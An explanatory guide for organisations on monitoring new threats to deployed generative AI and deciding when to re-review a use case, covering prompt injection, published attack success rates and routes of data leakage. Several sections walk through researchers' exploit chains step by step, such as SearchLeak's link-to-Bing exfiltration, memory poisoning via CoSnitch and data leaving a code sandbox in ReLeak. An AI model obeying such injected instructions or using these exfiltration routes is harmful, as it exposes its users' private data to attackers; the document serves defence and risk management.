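# Monitoring new threats to generative AI deployments and deciding when to review a use case

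## Why can an approved use of generative AI become unsafe later?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code from patterns in the material it was trained on. Organisations use it to summarise documents, answer customers and write programs. Most of them buy access to a model rather than build one. They connect it to their own data and decide beforehand what staff may use it for. Such an organisation is a *deployer*. Each purpose it approves, with the users, data and actions it permits, is a *use case*. The *approval record* states what the organisation approved and the assumptions behind that approval.

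An approval is a judgement made at one point in time. Afterwards, researchers and criminals find better attacks, the deployer connects more data or adds features, and suppliers change the underlying products, but the approval record is not updated. A use that was acceptable in March can be unsafe by October even though nobody made a mistake in approving it, and often nothing in the daily work shows the change. Monitoring is meant to detect such changes and identify the few that need a fresh decision.

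### The parts of a deployment

A hypothetical insurer buys an e-mail assistant from a software vendor. A customer writes to ask whether her policy covers a burst pipe. The assistant reads her message, looks up her policy record and drafts a reply. An employee reads the draft, corrects it where necessary and sends it.

The *deployment* is the running system behind this exchange. It uses a large language model (LLM), a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The model holds no information about this customer, so each time a message arrives, the vendor's software assembles one long text: standing instructions about tone and what the assistant may promise, the customer's e-mail, and the passages of her policy that a search has found. The software sends that text to the *model provider*, the company that trains or hosts the model, and receives either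 a draft or a request to use a tool. A tool is ordinary software that the model can call, for example to search the policy records or save a draft.

| Part | In the insurer's assistant | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model on the provider's servers | Model provider |
| Instructions | Standing text on tone, scope and promises | Vendor and insurer |
| Data | Customer e-mails and policy records | Insurer; for e-mails, anyone who writes in |
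| Tools | Searching records, saving drafts, sending messages | Vendor and insurer |
| Settings | Who has access; whether a person must send each reply | Vendor sets the defaults, insurer may override them |

No single party controls the whole system, and anyone who has the insurer's e-mail address can place text in front of the model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, covers *agentic* systems, which plan and act through tools without continuous human intervention. The agencies warn that every component of such a system gives an attacker another way in. The insurer's assistant is one of the less autonomous systems of this kind as long as a person sends the replies.

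Shared control also makes faults harder to trace. In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary profile for generative AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes that generative AI systems often combine many third-party components and data sources, and that a problem may be difficult to attribute to any one of them.

### What the approval rests on

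The insurer's approval record lists three assumptions:

- Staff send every reply.
- The model provider does not train its models on the insurer's data.
- The deployment calls a *pinned version* of the model, meaning a fixed, dated version, as opposed to a name that always points to the newest one.

The employee who presses send is the last check on a wrong or manipulated draft. The promise not to train on customers' details keeps them out of future models, which might otherwise reproduce them for strangers. Because the model version is pinned, the tests the insurer ran before approval still apply to the model now in service.

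NIST advises organisations to document the assumptions and limitations behind an intended use, and to keep an inventory of their generative AI systems. An inventory entry should cover the underlying models and their versions, known issues from public databases, and the people responsible for oversight. Without those details, nobody can later tell whether a piece of news concerns the system.

All three of the insurer's assumptions depend partly on other companies. The vendor can change the sending feature, and the provider decides how long an old model version stays available. An administrator can look up both of those. But the insurer has no practical way to observe whether the provider trains on the data, and has only the contract and the provider's word. The insurer also assumed, without writing it down, that no one had yet shown a working attack on assistants of this kind. Approval records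 probably contain many such gaps, since people seldom list what they take for granted.

### How the facts change after approval

The evidence for an approval is incomplete even on the day it is given. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025. It points out that organisations mostly test AI systems in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that the same input can produce different outputs at different times. Workshop participants named "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" as a difficulty, and asked how to keep technical and policy documents up to date with the systems they describe. The publication collects practitioners' views, so it is good evidence that the problem is familiar, but it does not measure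 how often approvals go out of date.

Deployers make some of the changes themselves. A team that finds the assistant useful will want to give it access to claims files as well as policies, or to let a second department use it. NIST recommends reassessing a model's risks after an organisation adds retrieval from its own documents, and whenever it uses a third-party model in a way that the initial testing did not cover.

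The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, e-mail and contracts, and checks those permissions only at first deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in its workflow, gains the agent's access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts because the actions are logged as those of a trusted agent. The broad access was unwise from the start, but the danger grew as more systems came to rely on the agent without any further review of its permissions.

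An approval record that nobody revisits resembles a smaller, technical failure that the agencies describe. If software checks a permission only once, at start-up, an attacker can use the stale "allow" decision after circumstances have changed.

Suppliers can also change what an approved tool makes available. GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) announced in July that new models in Copilot, the company's coding assistant, would be available to business customers by default. Previously, an administrator had to turn on each one. Customers had 28 days to opt out before the policy took effect on 26 August. GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026) confirmed that the policy would not override customers' deliberate choices to enable or disable a model. The policy also excluded open-weight models (those anyone can download) and models outside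 GitHub's data retention agreement. The change therefore affected customers who had never configured a model either way. An organisation might have assumed that an untouched setting kept a model unavailable, but under the new policy the same setting made it available.

In *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays*, Alamo (2026) reported that on 10 November Google began switching on AI summaries of long e-mail threads and a drafting tool for adult users of Workspace, its office suite for organisations. Both were "ON by default", according to Google's notice, though each user could disable them. A business that had approved Gmail only as an e-mail service now had generative AI summarising its correspondence.

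Neither change was a security flaw, and many customers will have welcomed both. But they altered what a deployment contained without any decision by the deployer. Such features can also be missing from an organisation's records. NIST advises organisations to define which generative AI features inside other software they exempt from their inventory. This is sensible, but an exempt feature may have no approval record to reopen.

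### How ordinary software differs

A known flaw in ordinary software usually sits in a particular piece of code in particular versions of a product. It receives a CVE, a public identifier for a single software vulnerability, and the maker issues a patch. The operator checks which version it runs and installs the patch, which resolves the issue.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a badly written site executes them. Programmers can write queries in a way that guarantees the database will never treat a visitor's input as a command. Attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare. A language model has no such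 internal boundary between instructions and data, so David C expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Developers can make it less likely and limit the damage, but he writes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

A deployer can require a patch before approving ordinary software with a known flaw, but approving an assistant that reads e-mail from strangers means accepting a remaining risk. The size of that risk depends on what attackers can currently do and what the assistant can currently reach, and both can change while the model stays the same.

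A generative AI deployment also contains a lot of ordinary software, such as the connector to the policy database, and flaws there are patched in the usual way. Conventional systems can also fail for reasons other than bad code. The *Vulnerability* page from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, lists configuration decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment among the causes. Generative AI makes these causes more prominent and adds a weakness in the model that no update reliably removes.

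### From a finding to a decision

A *threat* is a way in which someone or something could cause harm through the system. NIST's *threat* glossary entry covers any circumstance or event that could do damage, including accidents as well as attacks. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets a threat succeed, and NIST's *vulnerability* entry includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in the system itself. At the insurer, a fraudster who wants another customer's details is a threat. The assistant's ability to search every policy record, regardless of who is writing in, is a vulnerability, and so is a staff habit of sending drafts unread. The insurer can't eliminate fraudsters, but it can limit which records the assistant searches and get staff to read drafts before sending them.

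A *finding* is any new piece of information about a threat, a vulnerability or a change that may affect a deployment. It can be a research paper, a supplier's notice or a complaint from a colleague. Handling one takes five steps:

1. The finding arrives, and someone records it with its source and date.
2. That person matches it to deployments, using the inventory to see which systems have the model, tool or data flow in question. Many findings go no further.
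3. For each match, an assessor judges *severity*: how bad the finding is for that deployment, given the likely harm and how easy the weakness is to exploit. The same finding can be trivial for one system and grave for another.
4. The assessor compares the result with the *triggers*, conditions set in advance that oblige the organisation to review a use case. If the finding meets none, the assessor notes the reason and files it.
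5. If it meets one, the organisation holds a *review*, a fresh decision on whether, and under what conditions, the use case may continue.

Setting triggers in advance matters because the people who judge a finding often depend on the system or argued for it, and a rule set before the finding is harder for them to bend. Practitioners in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe wanted "deviation thresholds" that would prompt corrective action or a review, and NIST recommends that organisations set specific criteria for deactivating a system and revisit them regularly. However, triggers cover only the problems that somebody foresaw.

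### Three events at the insurer

In the year after approval the insurer's assistant meets three events, all invented like the insurer itself.

First, a researcher publishes a working exploit for e-mail assistants of this kind. An attacker sends an ordinary-looking message with hidden instructions. The model follows them, retrieves records unrelated to the sender, and puts their contents in the reply. The approval record is still accurate, because staff still send every reply. But the attack is no longer theoretical, and the approval now depends much more on an employee who may be checking a hundred drafts a day.

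A few months later the vendor switches on automatic sending for routine enquiries, so the assumption about staff no longer holds. The only warning is a line in the vendor's release notes. A security team that follows only reports of attacks would miss the change, because it involves no attacker and no CVE.

Then the provider retires the pinned version, so the insurer can no longer stay on it. Depending on how the vendor built the assistant, requests either fail or go to a newer model. The newer model may resist hidden instructions better or worse than the old one, and the insurer cannot tell which from its existing test results, because those tests were run on the old model.

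The events also make each other more dangerous. An employee could still stop the exploit from exposing customer records if replies weren't sent automatically, and without the exploit, the main worry about automatic sending would be a wrong answer. Together, they let a stranger send an e-mail and receive another customer's record without any employee seeing it. An assessor who checked the news of automatic sending against only the original approval record, which predates the exploit, would see a convenience feature with some risk of error. The insurer therefore has to judge each finding against the deployment and known attacks at the time the finding arrives.

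## How does prompt injection work, and why is it hard to fix?

The stranger's e-mail in the insurer example works because it reaches the model in the same text as the standing instructions. A programmer can tell the instructions from the material to be processed, but the model receives both as a single sequence of *tokens* (words and fragments of words), with no separate channel for instructions. A sentence in the e-mail can therefore influence the output in the same way as a sentence from the insurer.

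Developers train models to give priority to the deployer's instructions, and the software around a model can label outside material as data or scan it for suspicious passages. David C describes these methods as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. The methods usually work, but they still fail on some inputs. Ordinary customers will rarely enter those inputs by chance, but an attacker can search for them.

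### Direct and indirect injection

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the system. A visitor to a public chatbot might do this to make it ignore its rules about what it may promise. Unless the chatbot is badly built, the visitor can still reach only the data and tools it offers to everyone.

In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in an e-mail, web page or file and waits for a model to process it for someone else. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), a security company's account of a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, describes the effect: "The victim never sees the instruction; only the model does." In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV against the job's requirements, but the applicant has hidden a sentence in the CV instructing the model to approve them.

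Indirect injection is the greater concern for most deployers, because the model works with the permissions of the person it is helping. The sender of an e-mail has no account at the insurer, but the assistant that processes the e-mail can search policy records, and a successful injection lets the sender direct that search.

Some attacks fall between the two. Several assistants accept a question inside a web address, so an attacker can write a link that, when clicked, enters the attacker's words as if the user had typed them. A defence that treats documents as suspect and the user's requests as trustworthy would miss this attack.

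### Three conditions for data theft

An injected instruction can only change what the model produces. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, says an attacker can use one to steal data when the system has access to private data, processes content that an attacker can write, and can send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

The insurer's assistant meets all three once automatic sending is on. The insurer could remove any one of them:

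| Condition | In the insurer's assistant | How to remove it | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | Search across all policy records | Open only the verified sender's own record | Distort the reply |
| Exposure to untrusted content | E-mails from anyone | Pass on only form fields that staff have checked | Plant text in another source, such as an attached file |
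| A channel outwards | Automatic replies, and any web address the software opens | Leave sending to staff and block outside web requests | Mislead the employee who reads the draft |

Each of these changes lowers the harm even if attackers fool the model as often as before. If the assistant can open only the sender's own record, an attacker who takes full control of it can see only their own policy. For this to work, the insurer must verify the sender's identity with something more reliable than the e-mail address, which is easy to forge.

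The conditions apply to theft by injection. Data also leaks without injected instructions. Injection can do harm without stealing anything. The job applicant, for example, aims to corrupt a decision, which requires neither private data nor a way to send data out.

Of the three, the outward channel is the easiest to overlook. When a browser displays an image from the web, it sends the image's address to the server that hosts it. If a model has written a policy number into that address, the server's owner can read the number in the server's log. The user sees only a picture or a broken image and doesn't know that any data was sent. Any feature that opens a web address can send data out this way, including features people don't usually think of as communication.

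### SearchLeak

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes an attack that the company's researchers built against Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search. This product answers an employee's questions from company mail, calendars and files. The data moved as follows:

1. The attacker sends an employee a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contains a search request, and the request contains the attacker's instructions.
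2. The employee clicks. Copilot opens in the employee's signed-in session and processes the request as though the employee had typed it.
3. Copilot searches the employee's data and writes an answer that includes an image, with the stolen text inside the image's address.
4. The browser requests the image from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, before a safeguard has finished making the answer harmless. The page's security rules permit requests to Bing.
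5. Bing's server follows the address to the attacker's server, which logs the stolen text.

The employee only had to click the link once. Without logging in, the attacker could then reach whatever the employee could open through Copilot. According to Varonis, this could include e-mails with security codes and password-reset links, meeting notes, salary information and acquisition plans. Filters that block suspicious links were unlikely to help, because the link led to Microsoft.

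Only the first weakness in the chain was specific to AI. The other two, a safeguard that acted too late and a server that fetched any address it received, are types of web flaw that are more than a decade old. Varonis says the attack needed all three. Developers can fix each one in ordinary software, without changing the model.

Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in early June, before the researchers published, and that customers had nothing to install. Microsoft labelled the flaw critical, although The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives numerical scores of only 6.5 and 7.5 out of 10.

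Researchers made the attack work, but WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) found no public evidence of active exploitation at the time of disclosure. A customer could still have lost data without noticing, because the stolen text left through Bing and Varonis describes such attacks as extremely difficult for security teams to detect.

### The same weakness in other products

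A year before SearchLeak, Ravia (2025) described a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The attacker sent an employee an e-mail containing instructions for the model, and the employee didn't have to click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about an everyday matter, the system retrieved the e-mail along with other material, and the model followed the instructions. The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the chat history and files it had fetched. The data left in an image request that Microsoft Teams passed on. Ravia's team at the security company Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and the team knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack.

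Three more sets of findings followed in the second half of 2026. CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and could expose mail, calendars and files from any service the user had connected. Two other flaws affected Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's project-tracking and documentation software. Varonis found one, which *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports, and PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes the other. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, found by Cato AI Labs, the new name for Ravia's team. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the routes and dates.

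| Flaw | What the victim did | How the data left | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSnitch | Clicked a link | Copilot's tool for fetching web pages | Microsoft, August 2026; reported December 2025 |
| RovoBlast | Clicked a link | Rovo's web research agent | Atlassian, by 10 August 2026 |
| Second Rovo flaw | Uploaded a file with planted text | Rovo's tool for opening web addresses | None when PromptArmor published, over two months after reporting it |
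| ReLeak | Asked Copilot an ordinary work question | An image, a saved file or program code | Microsoft, September to November 2026; reported July and August |

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, and nobody has publicly tied any of them to criminals. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch. PointGuard AI's *RovoBlast Turns Enterprise AI Search Into Data Exfiltration* found no public confirmation of real attacks through Rovo, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Cato knows of no real attacks using ReLeak. Most of these statements come from companies that sell protection against such attacks and would gain from announcing victims. Their reports of finding none are therefore fairly credible, though they see only some of the attacks that occur.

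Individual fixes have not ended the problem because data can leave Copilot by several routes. EchoLeak sent data out through Teams, and SearchLeak sent it through Bing. One of the ReLeak attacks again used an image that Bing fetched, and Microsoft closed that route on 15 November, five months after it fixed SearchLeak. The other two ReLeak attacks used Copilot's newer abilities to write files and run code. Faisal paraphrases the researchers as saying that each ability Copilot gained became a new way for data to leave. A year after EchoLeak, Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made".

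In two of the cases, the attack also got past a safeguard that an approval might rely on. Atlassian lets an organisation switch off web search for Rovo, but PromptArmor's attack worked with the setting off because Rovo could still use its tool for opening web pages. An approval record could have correctly stated that web search was disabled, even though data could still leave. Copilot runs program code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no network access, but the ReLeak researchers got data out of it. A deployer who relies on such a barrier needs evidence that somebody has tested it.

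With CoSnitch, Varonis showed that a planted web page could write an instruction into Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked the assistant to summarise the page. The instruction then applied to later conversations, and changing the user's password did not remove it. After such a flaw, a deployer may have to inspect stored memories as well as confirm that the supplier has fixed the flaw.

### Measured success rates

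Model providers test how often injected instructions succeed, and publish some of the results in *system cards*, the documents that accompany a new model. The results vary widely with the task. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 card for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

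Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, and the UK AI Security Institute compared models across 19 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness* (hugobowne), a summary of Anthropic's April results, reports that a single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview. Even with 100 attempts, the rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero. Digital Applied (2026) gives attack success rates in coding tasks of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, released in June, and 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The attackers in that test could adapt their approach and had 200 attempts per scenario.

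Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures, in which the model withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside material, succeeded nearly 3% of the time, and they matter most for an assistant that reads e-mail. OpenAI's figures come from a different test than those for Anthropic's models, so they do not show whether GPT-6 Sol is weaker or stronger.

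A low rate for one attempt can still mean a high risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). At 0.1% per attempt, the chance is about 10% over 100 attempts and about 63% over 1,000. An e-mail costs almost nothing to send, and one attacker can write to thousands of employees at many organisations.

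Real attempts are not independent. If they were, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would push the chance of at least one success above 99% within 25 attempts, but for Opus 4.6 it had reached only 78.6% after 200. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost always failed in others. The formula therefore tends to overstate the risk from an attacker who repeats similar attempts against one target, but it can understate the risk from one who learns from each failure.

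A deployer also needs to know whether a published attack success rate applies to each attempt or to a whole series of attempts. If Fable 5's 0.41% were the rate for each attempt, 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, it already accounts for repetition, and the model is far safer. A deployer comparing two models should establish which kind of rate each figure is before interpreting the difference between them.

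OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, reports that the company's latest models score so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests no longer reveal much. OpenAI responded by training a model to act as the attacker. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test built around long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, still records successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in that result. But the result is compatible with the near-zero attack success rates elsewhere, since a stronger attacker will find weaknesses that an older test misses.

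The large fall from about 18% to 0.1% gives a deployer good reason to prefer the more resistant model. But neither figure is the rate for the insurer's assistant, which has its own instructions, tools and data. The same model's rate was 0% in coding and 17.8% on screen, which shows how much results can vary with the setting.

### The argument over whether a fix is possible

In an article for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns that security staff who remember how programmers solved SQL injection may expect a similar fix for prompt injection, or a product that provides one. He advises them to distrust any product that claims to stop the attacks. Filters that look for known wording are particularly weak, because attackers can phrase the same instruction in endless ways.

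David C suggests a different comparison, with the *confused deputy*, a program that has more privileges than the person making a request and can be tricked into using them on that person's behalf. Programmers can usually fix such a program by making it check whose request it is carrying out. He calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no dependable way to make that check. He therefore tells designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

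David C's argument is a cautiously worded forecast based on how current models work. Somebody might yet design a model with a real internal boundary. Falling attack success rates do not contradict him, because he expects defences to reduce the risk. They do lower the remaining risk that a deployer has to accept, which may now be small enough for an assistant with little access.

The main reply is that a system's design can limit the harm from injected instructions that the model fails to refuse. David C largely agrees. He recommends safeguards in ordinary software that limit what the system can do, whatever the model produces, and points to two 2025 papers on such designs, by Debenedetti and colleagues and by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. He also passes on a rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes information from someone, its privileges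 should drop to that person's.

Under this rule, when an e-mail reached the insurer, software outside the model would verify the sender and allow access only to that customer's record. If the model then requested another customer's record, the software would block and log the request, however persuasive the e-mail was. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed requests like this can give early warning.

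Such limits remove some of the capabilities people buy these assistants for. The Record noted that one such solution would, as its author admits, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Under the privilege rule, the insurer's assistant could not compare a new claim with similar claims from other customers while handling the claimant's e-mail. A deployer who wants that comparison must accept some risk of injection, or divide the work so that the part of the system with wide access never processes the e-mail.

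Containment can also fail. SearchLeak got past the browser's rules, the second Rovo flaw made an organisation-wide setting ineffective, and ReLeak got data out of a sandbox. But these barriers were all ordinary software, so their makers could find and fix the faults. Once fixed, a barrier blocks a given route however the attacker words the message, which training has not yet guaranteed for a model.

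## How else does data leak from generative AI systems?

Customer data can leak even if the insurer blocks every injected instruction. An employee might paste a claim into the wrong website, or a fault at the provider might send one customer's answer to another. The table lists six such routes and, for each, the assumption in an approval record that a leak would invalidate.

| Route | Who can usually see it first | Assumption it breaks |
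|---|---|---|
| Staff enter confidential data into an unapproved tool | Deployer, if it monitors web traffic | Customer data goes only into the approved assistant |
| The provider keeps inputs or trains on them | Provider | The provider deletes inputs and does not train on them |
| A model repeats memorised training data | Whoever receives the output, often an outsider | No model has learned the deployer's data |
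| Retrieval opens files it should leave alone | Deployer's own staff | The assistant uses only what it should, for each employee |
| A fault mixes users' sessions or accounts | The stranger who receives the data, or the provider | The provider keeps its customers' data apart |
| A subcontractor loses logs or analytics | Subcontractor, then provider | The record names every company that holds the data |

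### Unapproved tools

An employee who finds the approved assistant slow may paste a customer's letter into a free chatbot instead. The letter then goes to a company that has no contract with the insurer. The approval record for the official assistant is still accurate, but the approval depended on an unwritten assumption that staff would use only that assistant.

The first sign is usually traffic in the insurer's own network logs to an AI service missing from its inventory. Digital.govt.nz's *Security and GenAI*, guidance for New Zealand's public agencies, recommends continuous monitoring and blocking of unapproved systems. Neither measure covers an employee's own phone. A log of visited addresses also doesn't show what anyone typed, so the insurer still has to ask the employee.

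An organisation that doesn't check for leaks may first hear of one from outsiders. In October 2026 the security news site Cybernews found an exposed cloud storage area belonging to 302.ai, which resells access to AI models. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that it held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the files also included business documents. Nobody has confirmed malicious access, but it remains possible. It is unclear how many of the documents came from staff acting without their employer's permission. An employer that didn't know its staff used 302.ai would have had no reason to ask whether its files were exposed.

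Staff can also make data public through a tool their employer has approved. Many assistants let a user create a link to a conversation, and anyone who has the link can read it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that shared conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, including work notes, had appeared in Google's search results. Anthropic replied that nobody can guess such links and that a user who shares a conversation makes it public. That is accurate, but an employee who creates a link for one colleague may not expect a search engine to find it. Outsiders noticed first in this case, since the search technique was circulating on Reddit. That technique no longer brings up the links. A deployer can check search results for its own name and, where the product allows it, turn off link sharing.

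### What the provider keeps

A provider may store the text of a request after the model has answered it, to trace faults, look for misuse or train later models. Digital.govt.nz warns that some applications keep users' input for training with no way to opt out, and that users often cannot get the data deleted.

Retaining data does not by itself expose it to anyone outside the provider, but it increases the amount that a later mistake can expose. The 302.ai chat logs could leak only because the company had kept them.

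Some providers offer business customers *zero data retention*, under which they don't store inputs and outputs after answering. This makes it harder to look for misuse, since investigators can't review past conversations. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a system in September 2026 that combines zero retention with automated misuse monitoring. A deployer that relies on a zero-retention term should check that it covers the account and features its staff use.

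A deployer can usually judge how a provider handles its data only from the contract, the provider's assurances, the account settings and any notice of changed data terms. Occasionally the deployer sees evidence in the product, such as an old conversation that reappears after the provider should have deleted it. If a provider trained on customers' data after promising not to, the breach could go unnoticed for years.

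### Memorised training data

If the provider does train on the insurer's e-mails, the model may later repeat parts of them. Training adjusts a model to predict the text it is shown, and the model can learn some passages, especially ones that occur many times, well enough to reproduce them word for word. NIST's profile for generative AI notes that attackers have got language models to reveal sensitive information from their training data, and that the risk can extend to data found in only a few training samples. For example, a stranger who typed the opening of a claim letter from the insurer's e-mails might receive the rest of it.

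The pinned version gives some protection because a fixed model cannot have learned from e-mails that staff sent after its training ended. The risk comes from the provider's later models, including ones the insurer never uses. Deployers can also create this risk by training a model on their own data. If the insurer trained its own copy of a model on past claims, anyone with access to that copy might be able to extract those claims, even without permission to view them in the claims database.

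A model may be leaking training data if its answer contains a real person's details that were in neither the request nor any document the system retrieved. A deployer can test whether its own data has reached a training set by adding an invented customer with a very unusual name to that data, then asking each new model about the customer. If the model gives the invented details without access to the record, the data has almost certainly reached a training set. If it doesn't, the data may still have been used, because models often fail to memorise a passage that appeared only once or twice in the training data.

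### Retrieval and file permissions

Many workplace assistants search with the permissions of the employee who asks. If someone saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff, the assistant can show it to any of them. Employees who previously had to know the file existed or come across it by accident may now find it by asking a general question about pay. The supplier will not send a notice, because no software has failed. Whoever approved the use case assumed that file permissions matched what people should see, but in an old file store they often do not.

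An employee who gets a surprising answer will probably notice this leak first but may have reasons not to mention it. The deployer can find it sooner by signing in with an ordinary employee's permissions and asking about salaries, dismissals and pending deals. Microsoft also lets administrators hide whole sites from Copilot (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, 2026).

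That article is mainly about the opposite problem, in which the restrictions were correct but the software did not apply them. An organisation can label an e-mail "Confidential" and set a *data loss prevention* policy, here a rule that stops Copilot Chat from using anything with that label. When the policy works, Copilot may mention that a matching message exists but does not disclose its contents. In early 2026 an error in Microsoft's code let Copilot use labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February, and a fix was rolling out a week later.

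Microsoft said that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorised to see", according to a BBC report carried by Ada Derana. The company's statement, quoted by GMX, describes the messages as ones the user had written. If so, few people, if any, read anything new to them. But the policy is meant to keep confidential mail out of AI processing, and some organisations will have promised a client or regulator that this would happen. For them, the policy failed even if nobody unauthorised read the mail. An employee might also have pasted a summary into a document with a wider readership, without the label that protected the original.

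Microsoft had not said how many organisations the fault affected, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026). Office 365 for IT Pros says it was unclear whether the error had always existed or came with a later change. The article's writer, a specialist in the product, didn't notice that the fault affected his own organisation until a reader's comment alerted him.

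Testing the assistant's behaviour would have revealed the fault, but checking the settings would not have, because they were correct. A deployer can run such a test by keeping a harmless labelled message in each mail folder and regularly asking the assistant about it.

### Mixed sessions and accounts

Providers serve many customers from the same machines, and those customers share connections between programs and *caches*, which hold recent results for reuse. If the software attaches a stored result to the wrong request, one customer receives another's data. cside's *AI API security* (2026) describes the best-known example, a March 2023 fault in a shared connection layer that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. The fault also exposed limited billing details of about 1.2% of paying subscribers.

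A similar failure affected Asana, which makes project-management software, in 2025. On 1 May it released a connector that let AI assistants work with its customers' projects. A bug in the connector, apparently present from the start, could give users access to other organisations' data. Asana found the bug on 4 June and took the connector offline at once, but customers heard about it only on 16 June, according to UpGuard (2025). Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that Asana estimated about 1,000 customers were affected. The data at risk included task details, comments and uploaded files, though there was no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. Asana offered customers logs on request so that they could check, and asked them to delete any data that wasn't theirs.

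The ChatGPT flaw that Check Point Research, a security company's research team, reported in September 2026 was partly a fault of this kind and partly an injection attack. ChatGPT runs program code in a *container*, a sandbox for one account. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains how two containers could nevertheless communicate:

1. Containers could not contact each other or the internet directly, but all of them fetched software packages from one internal service.
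2. That service let any container attach notes to a package, and any other container could read them, including containers belonging to other accounts.
3. An attacker left instructions in such a note. A prompt or shared conversation then led the victim's ChatGPT to look there while it answered an ordinary question.
4. ChatGPT carried out the instructions with the victim's permissions and left the results in the same place for the attacker to collect.

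In the demonstration, Check Point obtained e-mail data from the victim's connected Gmail account. An attacker could also take what the victim had written in the chat, and TechRadar notes that each app the victim had connected increased the amount of data at risk. The victim saw a normal reply. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the only clue was a label beside the answer, which the system logged after the data had been read. OpenAI has shut the service down. It is not known whether anyone used the channel against real ChatGPT users before then, but medianet reports that, according to Check Point, a later compromise of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, originated in the same internal service.

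Ordinary web flaws can also expose accounts. In October 2026, researchers at Parameter Labs showed that a shared ChatGPT conversation could run a malicious script in the browser of anyone who opened it while signed in, and that the script could copy all of that person's private chats. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw eight days after the researchers disclosed it to the company, and that the researchers had tested it only on their own accounts.

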